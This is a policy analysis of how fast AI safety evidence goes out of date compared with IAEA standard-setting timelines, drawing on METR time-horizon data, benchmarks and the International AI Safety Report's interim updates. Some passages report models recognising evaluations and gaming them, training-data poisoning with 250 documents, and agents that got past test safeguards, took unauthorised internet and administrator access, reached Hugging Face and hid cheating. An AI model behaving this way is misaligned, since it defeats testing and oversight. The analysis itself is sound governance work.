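| Stage | Fukushima amendments, plan of April 2012 | Full revision, plan of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission approves the proposal | October 2012 | March 2026 |
| Committees approve the first draft | October–November 2012 | Late 2028 |
| Member states begin to comment | December 2012 | Early 2029 |
| Staff address the comments | April 2013 | Early 2030 |
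| Commission endorses the text | October 2013 | Late 2030 |
| Board approves it | December 2013 | Early 2031 |
| IAEA publishes it | Early 2014 | Second quarter of 2031 |

The full revision was at the proposal stage in March 2026. CSN reports that the Commission considered documents on plant design at its meeting that spring, but does not say whether the Commission approved this proposal. If the agency keeps to its schedule, the revision interval will be 15 years. It could finish somewhat earlier if it adopts the changes that Rostechnadzor describes, but the Fukushima project's two-year overrun is a reason not to assume it will.

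Little of this time is spent working on the text. The plan estimates 400 weeks of expert effort, based on ten one-week meetings of up to 20 people and an average of one week's work per person between meetings. Twenty people working full time could do that in 20 weeks. The agency has allowed about two years to prepare the draft because the experts have other jobs and meet only occasionally. It expects its own technical officer to spend 60 weeks on a project that lasts almost six years. An AI body with permanent drafters and full-time reviewers could avoid much of this wait.

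### National rules for new reactors

National regulators have also moved ahead of the IAEA on new reactors, some of them more than a decade before its planned date of 2031. The IAEA's plan lists Russian rules for nuclear-powered ships from 2017, American guidance on reactors not cooled by ordinary water from 2018, and a Canadian design document from 2023. In March 2026 the NRC unveiled a licensing rule that applicants can use for any type of reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). Congress had asked for that rule in a law of January 2019, so it took about seven years. South Korea's regulator expects to finish adapting its framework in 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nuclear Safety Commission to Establish SMR Regulatory Framework by 2030*. When the subject is new and no accident has made the work urgent, much of the delay seems to come from working out what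 the rules should be, and an international body's approval procedure adds to it.

Russia has operated a floating nuclear plant since 2020, and China's gas-cooled demonstration reactor entered commercial operation in 2023. By 2031, several countries will have licensed new designs under their own rules, and each will have a reason to prefer an international text that matches what it has already approved. The IAEA will have more experience to draw on than it had in 2020, but its members may find it harder to agree. AI companies release new models far more often than anyone builds a reactor, so an AI body that waited as long as the IAEA could find many more products and national rules already in place.

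## Measurements of how quickly AI safety evidence ages

Hard tests of AI models have recently stayed useful for about six to 18 months. Even 18 months is much shorter than the 31.5-month minimum that the IAEA's manual sets for a volume of Safety Requirements. Other parts of a possible AI standard age differently. A threshold can lose its meaning gradually, a test method can fail all at once, and some principles have hardly aged. Most of the available figures measure what models can do rather than how dangerous they are.

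### Tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). After 14 months, the test no longer separated the leading models, as had happened earlier with MMLU.

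The hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark was finished by September 2026, much sooner than the trend in earlier scores implied. In late 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) put the best result on FrontierMath as a whole at about 25 per cent, up from about 10 per cent at the start of the year. At that rate, the benchmark would have lasted about four more years.

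ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, may have been a useful test for only about half a year. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored more than half of one per cent. In September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Only the first score leaves much room to measure better models. Because the result depends so much on the software, a safety standard with a pass mark would have to specify the software as well as the questions.

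SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, failed for a different reason. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and said 18 months later that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct answers. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of the questions in its FrontierMath benchmark. More reviewers might have caught some of these mistakes before publication, which is an argument for slow procedures.

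None of these three is a safety test. Among measures with a long public record, the closest to a safety test is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Regulators care about this because a model that can complete long tasks unaided could also carry out a long cyberattack that way.

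METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length *t*, the curve has the form

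P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR can estimate *h* well only if the model fails enough of the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the new suite was already "nearly saturated". *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

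METR released a suite with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. For more than six months before that release, METR could not reliably measure a model with a horizon longer than two working days. METR specialises in this work and needed no government's approval to change its tasks, so an international body would probably find it hard to do better.

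Estimates of the growth rate depend on the period. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling every 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, for the whole series since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the same release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR's new suite also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

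Forecasts also went out of date. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, or one working week. Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. A body that wrote several years of expected progress into a standard to save work would have to rely on predictions like these.

### Thresholds

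A training-compute threshold, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, measures risk to the extent that more training computation means more dangerous abilities. But developers have found ways to improve a model other than training it with more computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes inference-time scaling, in which a model uses more computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The gains have been particularly large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

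Computation spent on running a model weakens a threshold based on training computation, because the regulator classifies the model before anyone decides how much to spend on running it. Two companies could run the same model, with one using a hundred times as much computation on each question. That company would have the more capable system, but the training computation would be the same for both. Bengio and colleagues note that the benchmark gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, so a limit based on the abilities of 2023 models would have become too high.

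Training compute is still somewhat useful as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before the model exists, and the figure doesn't change if the model underperforms on a test. Bengio and colleagues also find that more training compute continues to improve models. Compute therefore makes sense as a first filter for deciding which developers must carry out tests, provided that regulators can also include a smaller model whose results are worrying.

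Capability thresholds are closer to the hazard, but models can cross them quickly. OpenAI's safety framework has a High level and, above it, a Critical level. OpenAI first treated a model launch as High for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Almost seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, according to *Path to Astra*. Under the IAEA's minimum times, a team that began work on 5 February would have spent those months getting its proposal approved.

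One company's experience with one hazard is limited evidence. Because OpenAI made the first designation as a precaution, the real gap in ability may also have been larger or smaller. But the case shows that a threshold's wording can still be adequate when the safeguards attached to it are not ready. A standard should specify the safeguards for the next level before any model reaches it.

Thresholds can also become hard to apply when tests stop giving a clear answer. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections against the misuse of biological or other dangerous knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies could neither prove that the models posed such a risk nor rule it out. Tests had been enough to rule out the risk in weaker models but not in these, so the companies chose caution. A standard needs a rule for this case, because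 a developer under commercial pressure might be less cautious.

### Methods

Most safety tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use, but this assumption has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that some models could tell when they were being evaluated and changed their behavior accordingly. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

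Replacing old questions with harder ones does not solve this problem, because a model that recognises the new test may still refuse a harmful request there and comply with the same request elsewhere, so the results can be just as falsely reassuring. Testers need a different method, such as making the test harder to recognise or checking the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Even METR, which tests ability more than conduct, has people check suspicious runs for cheating before it publishes a score.

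Nobody has measured the rate at which AI safety testing methods stop working, and there may not be one. A method can work for years and then fail with one new model. A fixed revision timetable is therefore of little use, and a standards body would do better to act when testers report that a method has stopped working.

### The arithmetic of lag

If a text has a preparation lag *L* and a revision interval *T*, the evidence behind it is *L* old at publication and *L* + *T* old just before the next edition appears. If people consult the text evenly over its life, the average age of the evidence is *L* + *T*/2.

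The IAEA's reactor design standard is an extreme example. If the 2016 edition had a preparation lag of 3.5 years and is revised after 15 years, its evidence is 3.5 years old at publication, 18.5 years old at revision, and 11 years old on average.

For AI, the same formula gives very different results depending on how quickly a body works. The last column of this table assumes that time horizons double every four months:

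| Text | *L* (months) | *T* (months) | Age of evidence (months) | Average age (months) | Growth in time horizon over the average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guide with the shortest preparation lag, revised every five years | 10 | 60 | 10–70 | 40 | About 1,000-fold |
| Yearly text, slow to prepare | 10 | 12 | 10–22 | 16 | 16-fold |
| Yearly text, quick to prepare | 2 | 12 | 2–14 | 8 | 4-fold |
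| Half-yearly text, quick to prepare | 2 | 6 | 2–8 | 5 | About 2.4-fold |

Shortening the preparation lag by a month lowers the average age by a month, twice as much as shortening the revision interval by a month. A body that publishes yearly with a ten-month lag would gain more by cutting the lag to two months than by publishing twice as often. Its members might also prefer this, since they would have fewer editions to adopt.

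Over the IAEA's 31.5 months, a time horizon that doubles every four months would double about 7.9 times and grow about 235-fold (2^(31.5/4)). With a doubling time of 196.5 days, it would double only 4.9 times and grow about 30-fold. If the best model could do a one-hour task when work on the standard began, the best model at publication could do a task of nearly six working weeks at the faster rate, or less than one working week at the slower rate.

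These results are very sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Even so, changing a four-month doubling time by 10 per cent either way gives increases ranging from about 140-fold to about 430-fold over 31.5 months. The safest conclusion is that a standard prepared at the IAEA's speed would apply to models far more capable than those its drafters had tested, though the size of the gap can't be estimated precisely.

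The formula also leaves out an initial delay, because outsiders usually can't test a model until its developer releases it or gives them access. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that METR learned of there. The first finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November, so a body relying on public evidence would have known nothing about it for about four months. After a model's release, METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure its time horizon, and it doesn't measure every model.

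### From time horizons to hazards

The harm a model can do depends on what it has access to, who is using it, how well its safeguards work and how well its targets defend themselves, so a 235-fold increase in time horizon does not mean a 235-fold increase in danger. A more capable model can be safer than its predecessor if its developer has controlled it better. METR also warns that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real work.

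How fast progress appears also depends on the scale. Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, it would rise by about 37 points over 31.5 months. This mostly describes the same progress as the 235-fold increase, though it sounds much less alarming. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. At 14 points a year, this horizon would double about every 4.3 months. Steady growth on the index is therefore exponential growth in time horizon, and is no reason to expect standards to last longer.

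The same proportional increase in time horizon can also require more improvement at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore move from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needed to get from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts some doubt on comparisons with the early years, but less on recent growth, because the best models had reached about 40 minutes by January 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and have since reached a working week.

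Performance on real work gives a stronger reason for caution. Naam estimates from company data that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap, though probably not all of it, arises because METR's human testers, by its own account, had little background in each task and took longer than an experienced employee would. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch itself, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

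AI agents' performance on real work is still changing within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The company cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. Even so, a safety assessment that relied on the March figure would have been out of date by October, when the estimated rate was twice as high.

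The most important of these measures depends on the hazard. Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as hacking, where an attack either gets into a system or doesn't. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which leading models' first-attempt success rate at reproducing real software vulnerabilities rose from below 10 per cent to almost 30 per cent in 2025. Benchmark trends may therefore be a fair guide to cyber risk, but they are a poorer guide to hazards that involve long laboratory work, which is hard to check automatically.

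AI adoption has grown more slowly than AI capability in much of the world. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, but Bengio and colleagues report that use was probably below 10 per cent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Slow adoption gives a standards body more time to address effects that build up through wide use, such as changes in employment. It gives much less protection against misuse, because one capable group can do serious harm with a model that most people have never tried.

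The pace could also increase. METR found that Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations: the index covers easily checked tasks, the earlier rate may have been unusually low, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Naam attributes much of it to Anthropic catching up with its competitors. OpenAI's version of the index shows a smaller difference, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. It would be unwise to set a revision interval that assumes the present rate will last.

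### What to revise in months and what in years

Test questions, reference scores and the software for running tests need revision within months. METR changed its tasks ten months after introducing the time horizon and again ten months later, but the second change came too late to prevent a long gap. The body could reasonably check the tests every three months and replace one when the leading models pass a score fixed in advance. It should have the harder version ready by then, because long tasks take time to write and check.

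The safeguards attached to a capability threshold also need review at least twice a year, because OpenAI went from High to Critical in seven months. The threshold's definition can last longer. "Able to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help" will describe the same ability in 2030 as in 2026, although the test for it will have changed several times. A training-compute limit needs review less often than the safeguards but more often than the definition. Checking each year what models just below the limit can do would show whether it still covers the right models.

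Principles can remain in place for years. The case for independent testing has, if anything, become stronger as developers' claims have become harder for outsiders to check. METR has kept its definition of the time horizon since March 2025 while replacing the tasks used to measure it, much as the IAEA intends to keep its Fundamentals stable.

However, some principles that seem permanent rest on an assumption that can fail. "Test every model before release" seemed sufficient when most of the risk began with release. Anthropic now uses unreleased models in its own research, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test. The principle should now be to test a model before anyone gives it significant access, inside or outside the company.

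## Interim updates: the record of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. Two interim updates, called Key Updates, came out between its first two full editions. The first cut the average age of the Report's evidence on AI capabilities from about eight months to a little over five. But the Report sets no rules, so its record is a better guide to publishing new findings quickly than to changing a standard.

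### Who controls the text

World leaders asked for the Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government commissioned it and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Report.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The Chair sets the scope, appoints the writers and has the final say on the wording. Governments and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report. If panel members disagree, the Chair and secretariat look for a consensus. If they can't find one, the Chair decides, and members who still object can ask for a footnote or appendix recording their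 view.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and states that the panel gave "technical feedback only". The list includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The UK government took inspiration for the rules from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line and by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence. The Report's Chair doesn't have to wait for governments to agree on wording, so he can finish the text sooner after the last evidence comes in. The drawback is that the Report doesn't commit any government to its findings. A chair with the same power over a safety standard could revise it quickly, but a state that the chair overruled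 would have little reason to adopt the new version.

### From the interim report to the second edition

The UK government published the rules on 1 February 2024 and planned two versions of the first report for that year. The earlier version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May, less than four months later. By comparison, IAEA staff need at least seven months to get a proposal for a new standard approved.

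The full first edition appeared on 29 January 2025, a month after its end-of-year target, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). It had 96 authors and 298 pages, according to GRIP's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*.

The first Key Update followed on 15 October 2025, with only about 20 pages before its references. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio explains that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks, which is too fast for a yearly publication. The second Key Update came out on 25 November, 41 days after the first. The second edition of the full report, with about 150 pages before its references, followed on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International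 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

The International AI Safety Report had two Key Updates between its first two editions. No further update or edition seems to have appeared in the ten months between the second edition and December 2026, although AI was changing at least as fast as before.

An interim update leaves the older text unchanged, so a reader who opens the first edition may not realise that parts of it are out of date. The UK government has reduced this risk by withdrawing its own copy of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and directing readers to the Report's website, where updates appear.

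### What the Key Updates added

The October update covered AI capabilities and their implications for risk. When the first edition appeared, reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were new and their importance was uncertain. By October all the major developers were training models this way. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had risen from about 40 per cent in late 2024 to over 60 per cent. They also reported that the length of tasks the best models could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, had grown from 18 minutes to more than two hours in a year. In a study they cited, language models were better at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols than 94 per cent of the experts tested. The update had a separate section on AI companions, which are apps designed for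 ongoing personal relationships, some with tens of millions of users.

The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), dealt with safeguards. It found that developers had become better at training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. An attacker could also make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts by slipping as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data. The number of companies with frontier safety frameworks, which describe the tests and protections they intend to use, had more than doubled in 2025 to at least 12. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) cautions that nobody yet knew how well these frameworks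 worked in practice.

Much of this material reappears in the second edition, including the two-hour time horizon, the mathematics results and the count of 12 companies. The same two people, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, led the writing of all three texts. Some of the work on an update therefore probably carried over to the next edition, so each update added less work than the number of documents suggests.

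### How old the evidence was

Bengio and colleagues finished the first edition in late 2024, and the newest figures in the October update are from August 2025. The table below takes 1 December 2024 and 31 August 2025 as the dates of the latest evidence. It covers evidence on AI capabilities during the 370 days between the two editions:

| What readers had | Greatest age of the latest evidence | Average age |
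|---|---|---|
| First edition only | 14.1 months | 8.0 months |
| First edition, then the October update | 10.5 months | 5.3 months |
| First edition, then a similar update in late July (hypothetical) | 7.8 months | 4.7 months |

The October update lowered the average age of the evidence by about a third. Publishing it in late July, halfway between the editions, could have lowered the average slightly more. The bigger benefit would have been that readers never had to rely on evidence more than eight months old.

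The November update made less difference because the second edition replaced its account of safeguards after only 70 days. If the update's evidence was about six weeks old at publication, a guess based on the October update, the average age of the evidence on safeguards fell from eight months to about six.

The full editions were also quick to produce. The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025 and came out only about two months later. By December 2026, however, that evidence was a year old. If time horizons double every four months, they grew about eightfold over that year.

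Even a short update can be out of date on the day it appears. The press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2025) corrects the update's SWE-bench figure of over 60 per cent, because the best score passed 70 per cent after the writers finished the text. The press release is a sensible place for the correction, but anyone who later downloads only the update will see the old figure.

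### A check on task length

The second edition's claims about task length are easy to check, because METR kept publishing new measurements. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the most capable systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people just over two hours. Their technical supplement puts the figure at 2.5 hours. The systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about 25 minutes.

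By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was about 12 hours, with a lower confidence bound of 5.3 hours. The edition's figure was therefore too low by a factor of at least two, and more likely five, within about a month of publication. By May, METR could no longer reliably measure the most capable models.

The second edition could not have included a model released after its cut-off, but its figure was already old. The October update also gives "over 2 hours", and Bengio and colleagues date that result to August 2025 in their article on the update. So the second edition, published only two months after its cut-off, seems to have repeated a result that was about six months old. A stated cut-off gives the latest date any evidence can come from, and important numbers may be much older. Printing a date beside each important number would fix this and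 take almost no extra work.

The second edition also gives a doubling time of about seven months, which readers could have used to update the figure. Starting from 2.5 hours in August 2025, that trend implies about 4.5 hours in February 2026, which is below the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. METR changed its set of tasks in January, so the old and new figures are not exactly comparable, but the change is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

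The edition's longer forecast is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if the trend continued, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several days with an 80 per cent success rate by 2030. METR's headline results use a 50 per cent rate, so they don't test this directly. The edition also lists independent multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish METR tasks that take a person about a working week. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks, so the statement was not clearly wrong by then, but it needed a qualification that an interim update could have supplied.

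### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider subject and a more formal mandate. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate. L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA* describes the panel's mandate as producing an annual report on the capabilities, risks and effects of AI.

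The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and culture as well as AI science and safety. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027. Between annual reports, the panel can publish thematic briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues.

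The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a more regular schedule, with each of the panel's working groups producing something every six months. A fixed schedule prevents long gaps between publications, whereas a brief can appear whenever the panel thinks it necessary.

The panel issued its first brief in September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the panel described how agents got around the safeguards on the test, gained internet and administrator access without permission, and concealed attempts to cheat. A half-yearly report might not have covered the incident until months later. The best arrangement is probably a fixed date for routine updates and a power to publish briefs in between,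 since neither is a good substitute for the other.

The UN report also served as a mid-year update to the International AI Safety Report, though the panel did not present it as one. In July the panel put the doubling time for the complexity of AI tasks at four to seven months, according to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026). The February edition of the International AI Safety Report had given only the seven-month figure. Over a year, complexity would grow about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate and eightfold at the four-month rate.

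The two reports differ even more on mathematics. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath. Phillips (2026) notes in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* that the UN panel reported a rise from 19 to 88 per cent in one year. The scores may cover different sets of problems, but a government relying on the February figure in July would have had badly outdated information.

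Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition of the Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel and limit overlap with it. They dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. If the two bodies also coordinated their publication dates, governments could have a new international assessment about every six months without either body writing more.

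### Objections to frequent updates

An update that a small team writes quickly may get less scrutiny. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues thank 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and about 70 individual reviewers. The October update lists five outside commenters, and the November update lists three. The review may have been wider than these acknowledgements suggest, because the same advisory panel gave technical feedback on all three texts, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) lists four Australian organisations as contributors to the October update.

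The October update has a weakness that more reviewers might have caught. It prominently features results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from more than 100 fields. Its reference list includes an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, and the title reports that about 30 per cent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. But the text mentions only "known shortcomings" in evaluation practices in general, so a reader would need to look up the reference to learn that the problem affects this exam.

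More review doesn't always lead to more careful wording, though. The October update reports that an AI system in a US government competition found 77 per cent of "synthetic" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws created for the competition. The summary of the second edition apparently describes the same result, but as 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The later wording could lead a policymaker to think that AI can already find most of the flaws in ordinary programs.

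In their article on the October update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the update kept the Report's high standards, expert input and backing from 30 countries. The claim about expert input is reasonable for a 20-page text on selected topics. The countries' backing is a weaker check on quality, because their nominees could advise on the text but had no power to approve it.

Readers may also tire of updates. The writers published four texts in just over a year, three of them within 16 weeks. They partly answer this concern in the article, arguing that people get used to progress so quickly that they need someone to take stock. Abilities that would have been startling a year earlier, they wrote, had become "footnotes in product updates". The short format also helps, and the Australian government reduced the October update to three findings for its own readers. These points support publishing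 updates, but they don't explain why two were needed within six weeks. A single update on capabilities and safeguards in late July would have given officials one fewer document and slightly fresher evidence on average, although their evidence would have been older in the last months before the second edition.

Updates also draw attention to whatever has changed most recently. Bengio and colleagues chose risk areas for the October update because there was significant new evidence on them, so someone who read only the updates would learn little about serious risks that had stayed the same. The writers partly corrected for this by including results that showed little change or poor performance. They reported that AI had hardly any overall effect on jobs and wages, and that the best agents completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks in realistic customer-service simulations.

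The problem is greater for a brief about a single incident. The UN panel's experts concluded from the Hugging Face breach that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", according to dpa-AFX. Bengio defended this by saying that researchers had seen misaligned goals in AI agents before, so the breach was not an isolated case. His reply is fair about the agents' behavior, but it is weaker support for a conclusion about safeguards in general. OpenAI's test had particular faults, including an internal tool that let agents communicate across runs that were meant to be separate. A standards body could use such an incident to suspend a faulty test at once, but should look at several more incidents before rewriting its general approach.

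### Whether the updates changed any rules

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations in the Report or its updates, so there is nothing in them to comply with, and a review team could not fault a country or a developer for ignoring them. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, its members' duties are to advise the Chair and to share and promote the findings at home.

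The press releases for the two Key Updates name no government or developer that changed a rule because of an earlier edition. The Australian government presents the October update as information, adding only that it points to a need for more work on governing AI. These sources give no reason to assume the report had an effect, but they are only weak evidence that it had none, because officials seldom credit a single document for a decision and a press release on publication day comes too early to report one.

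In the best-documented case, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added protections against biological misuse when Bengio and colleagues described them in the October update. Likewise, the November update counted safety frameworks that companies had already published. The updates followed what the leading companies were doing, though they may have helped other developers and governments learn about it.

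The UN panel's brief appeared on the same day that 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". The UN Secretary-General also noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Given the timing, the brief probably did not prompt the declaration. More likely, both were responses to the summer's incidents.

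AISI may provide a clearer test. On 30 November 2026 its leaders wrote to the British prime minister that they would soon publish draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated AI research, and risk management (Inc. Russia, 2026). Since AISI also houses the Report's secretariat, its staff are well placed to work new evidence into a standard. In the same letter, AISI's leaders warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Even frequent updates would miss those models if they relied on published evidence.

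An interim update could have some force without changing a standard if reviewers had to take it into account. An AI body could add questions to its reviews after each update, as the IAEA did after Fukushima. Reviewers could then report a newly discovered weakness, but they could not treat it as a breach until the body had revised the standard.

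## Living documents: evidence from medicine and from AI safety frameworks

A revision to a living document changes the standard itself, unlike an interim update. Medical organisations have revised their advice in this way for years and have measured the results. Several important AI texts are also called living documents, but their owners have revised them at very different speeds. One company used a revision to withdraw its best-known promise.

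### What a living document needs

Anyone can call a text "living". In practice it needs:

- a trigger, meaning a stated event that obliges the authors to consider a revision
- a watch, meaning that someone regularly searches for such events
- numbered versions, so that readers know which text they have
- a change log that records what changed and why
- a transition period between publication and the date the new text takes effect
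- a rule for retiring text that no longer serves its purpose.

A living document needs defined conditions that trigger a revision and someone monitoring for them. Without both, it is an ordinary document that someone intends to revise someday. Version numbers, a change log and a transition period matter more to the people who have to comply.

### How soon medical advice goes out of date

Clinical guidelines advise doctors on diagnosis and treatment. In 2001, Shekelle and colleagues studied 17 of them from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes their method. They surveyed clinical experts, 71 per cent of whom responded, and searched reviews, editorials and commentaries instead of every new study. This kept the work manageable, as they had to review only 208 of the 7,150 articles they found.

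*Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that seven of the 17 guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid. The researchers reached no conclusion on the last. They estimated that 90 per cent of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 4.6) and that half were out of date after 5.8 years (5.0 to 6.6), so they advised reassessing guidelines every three years. The sample was small and nobody had validated the method, so the exact figures matter less than the general finding that most guidelines lasted for years.

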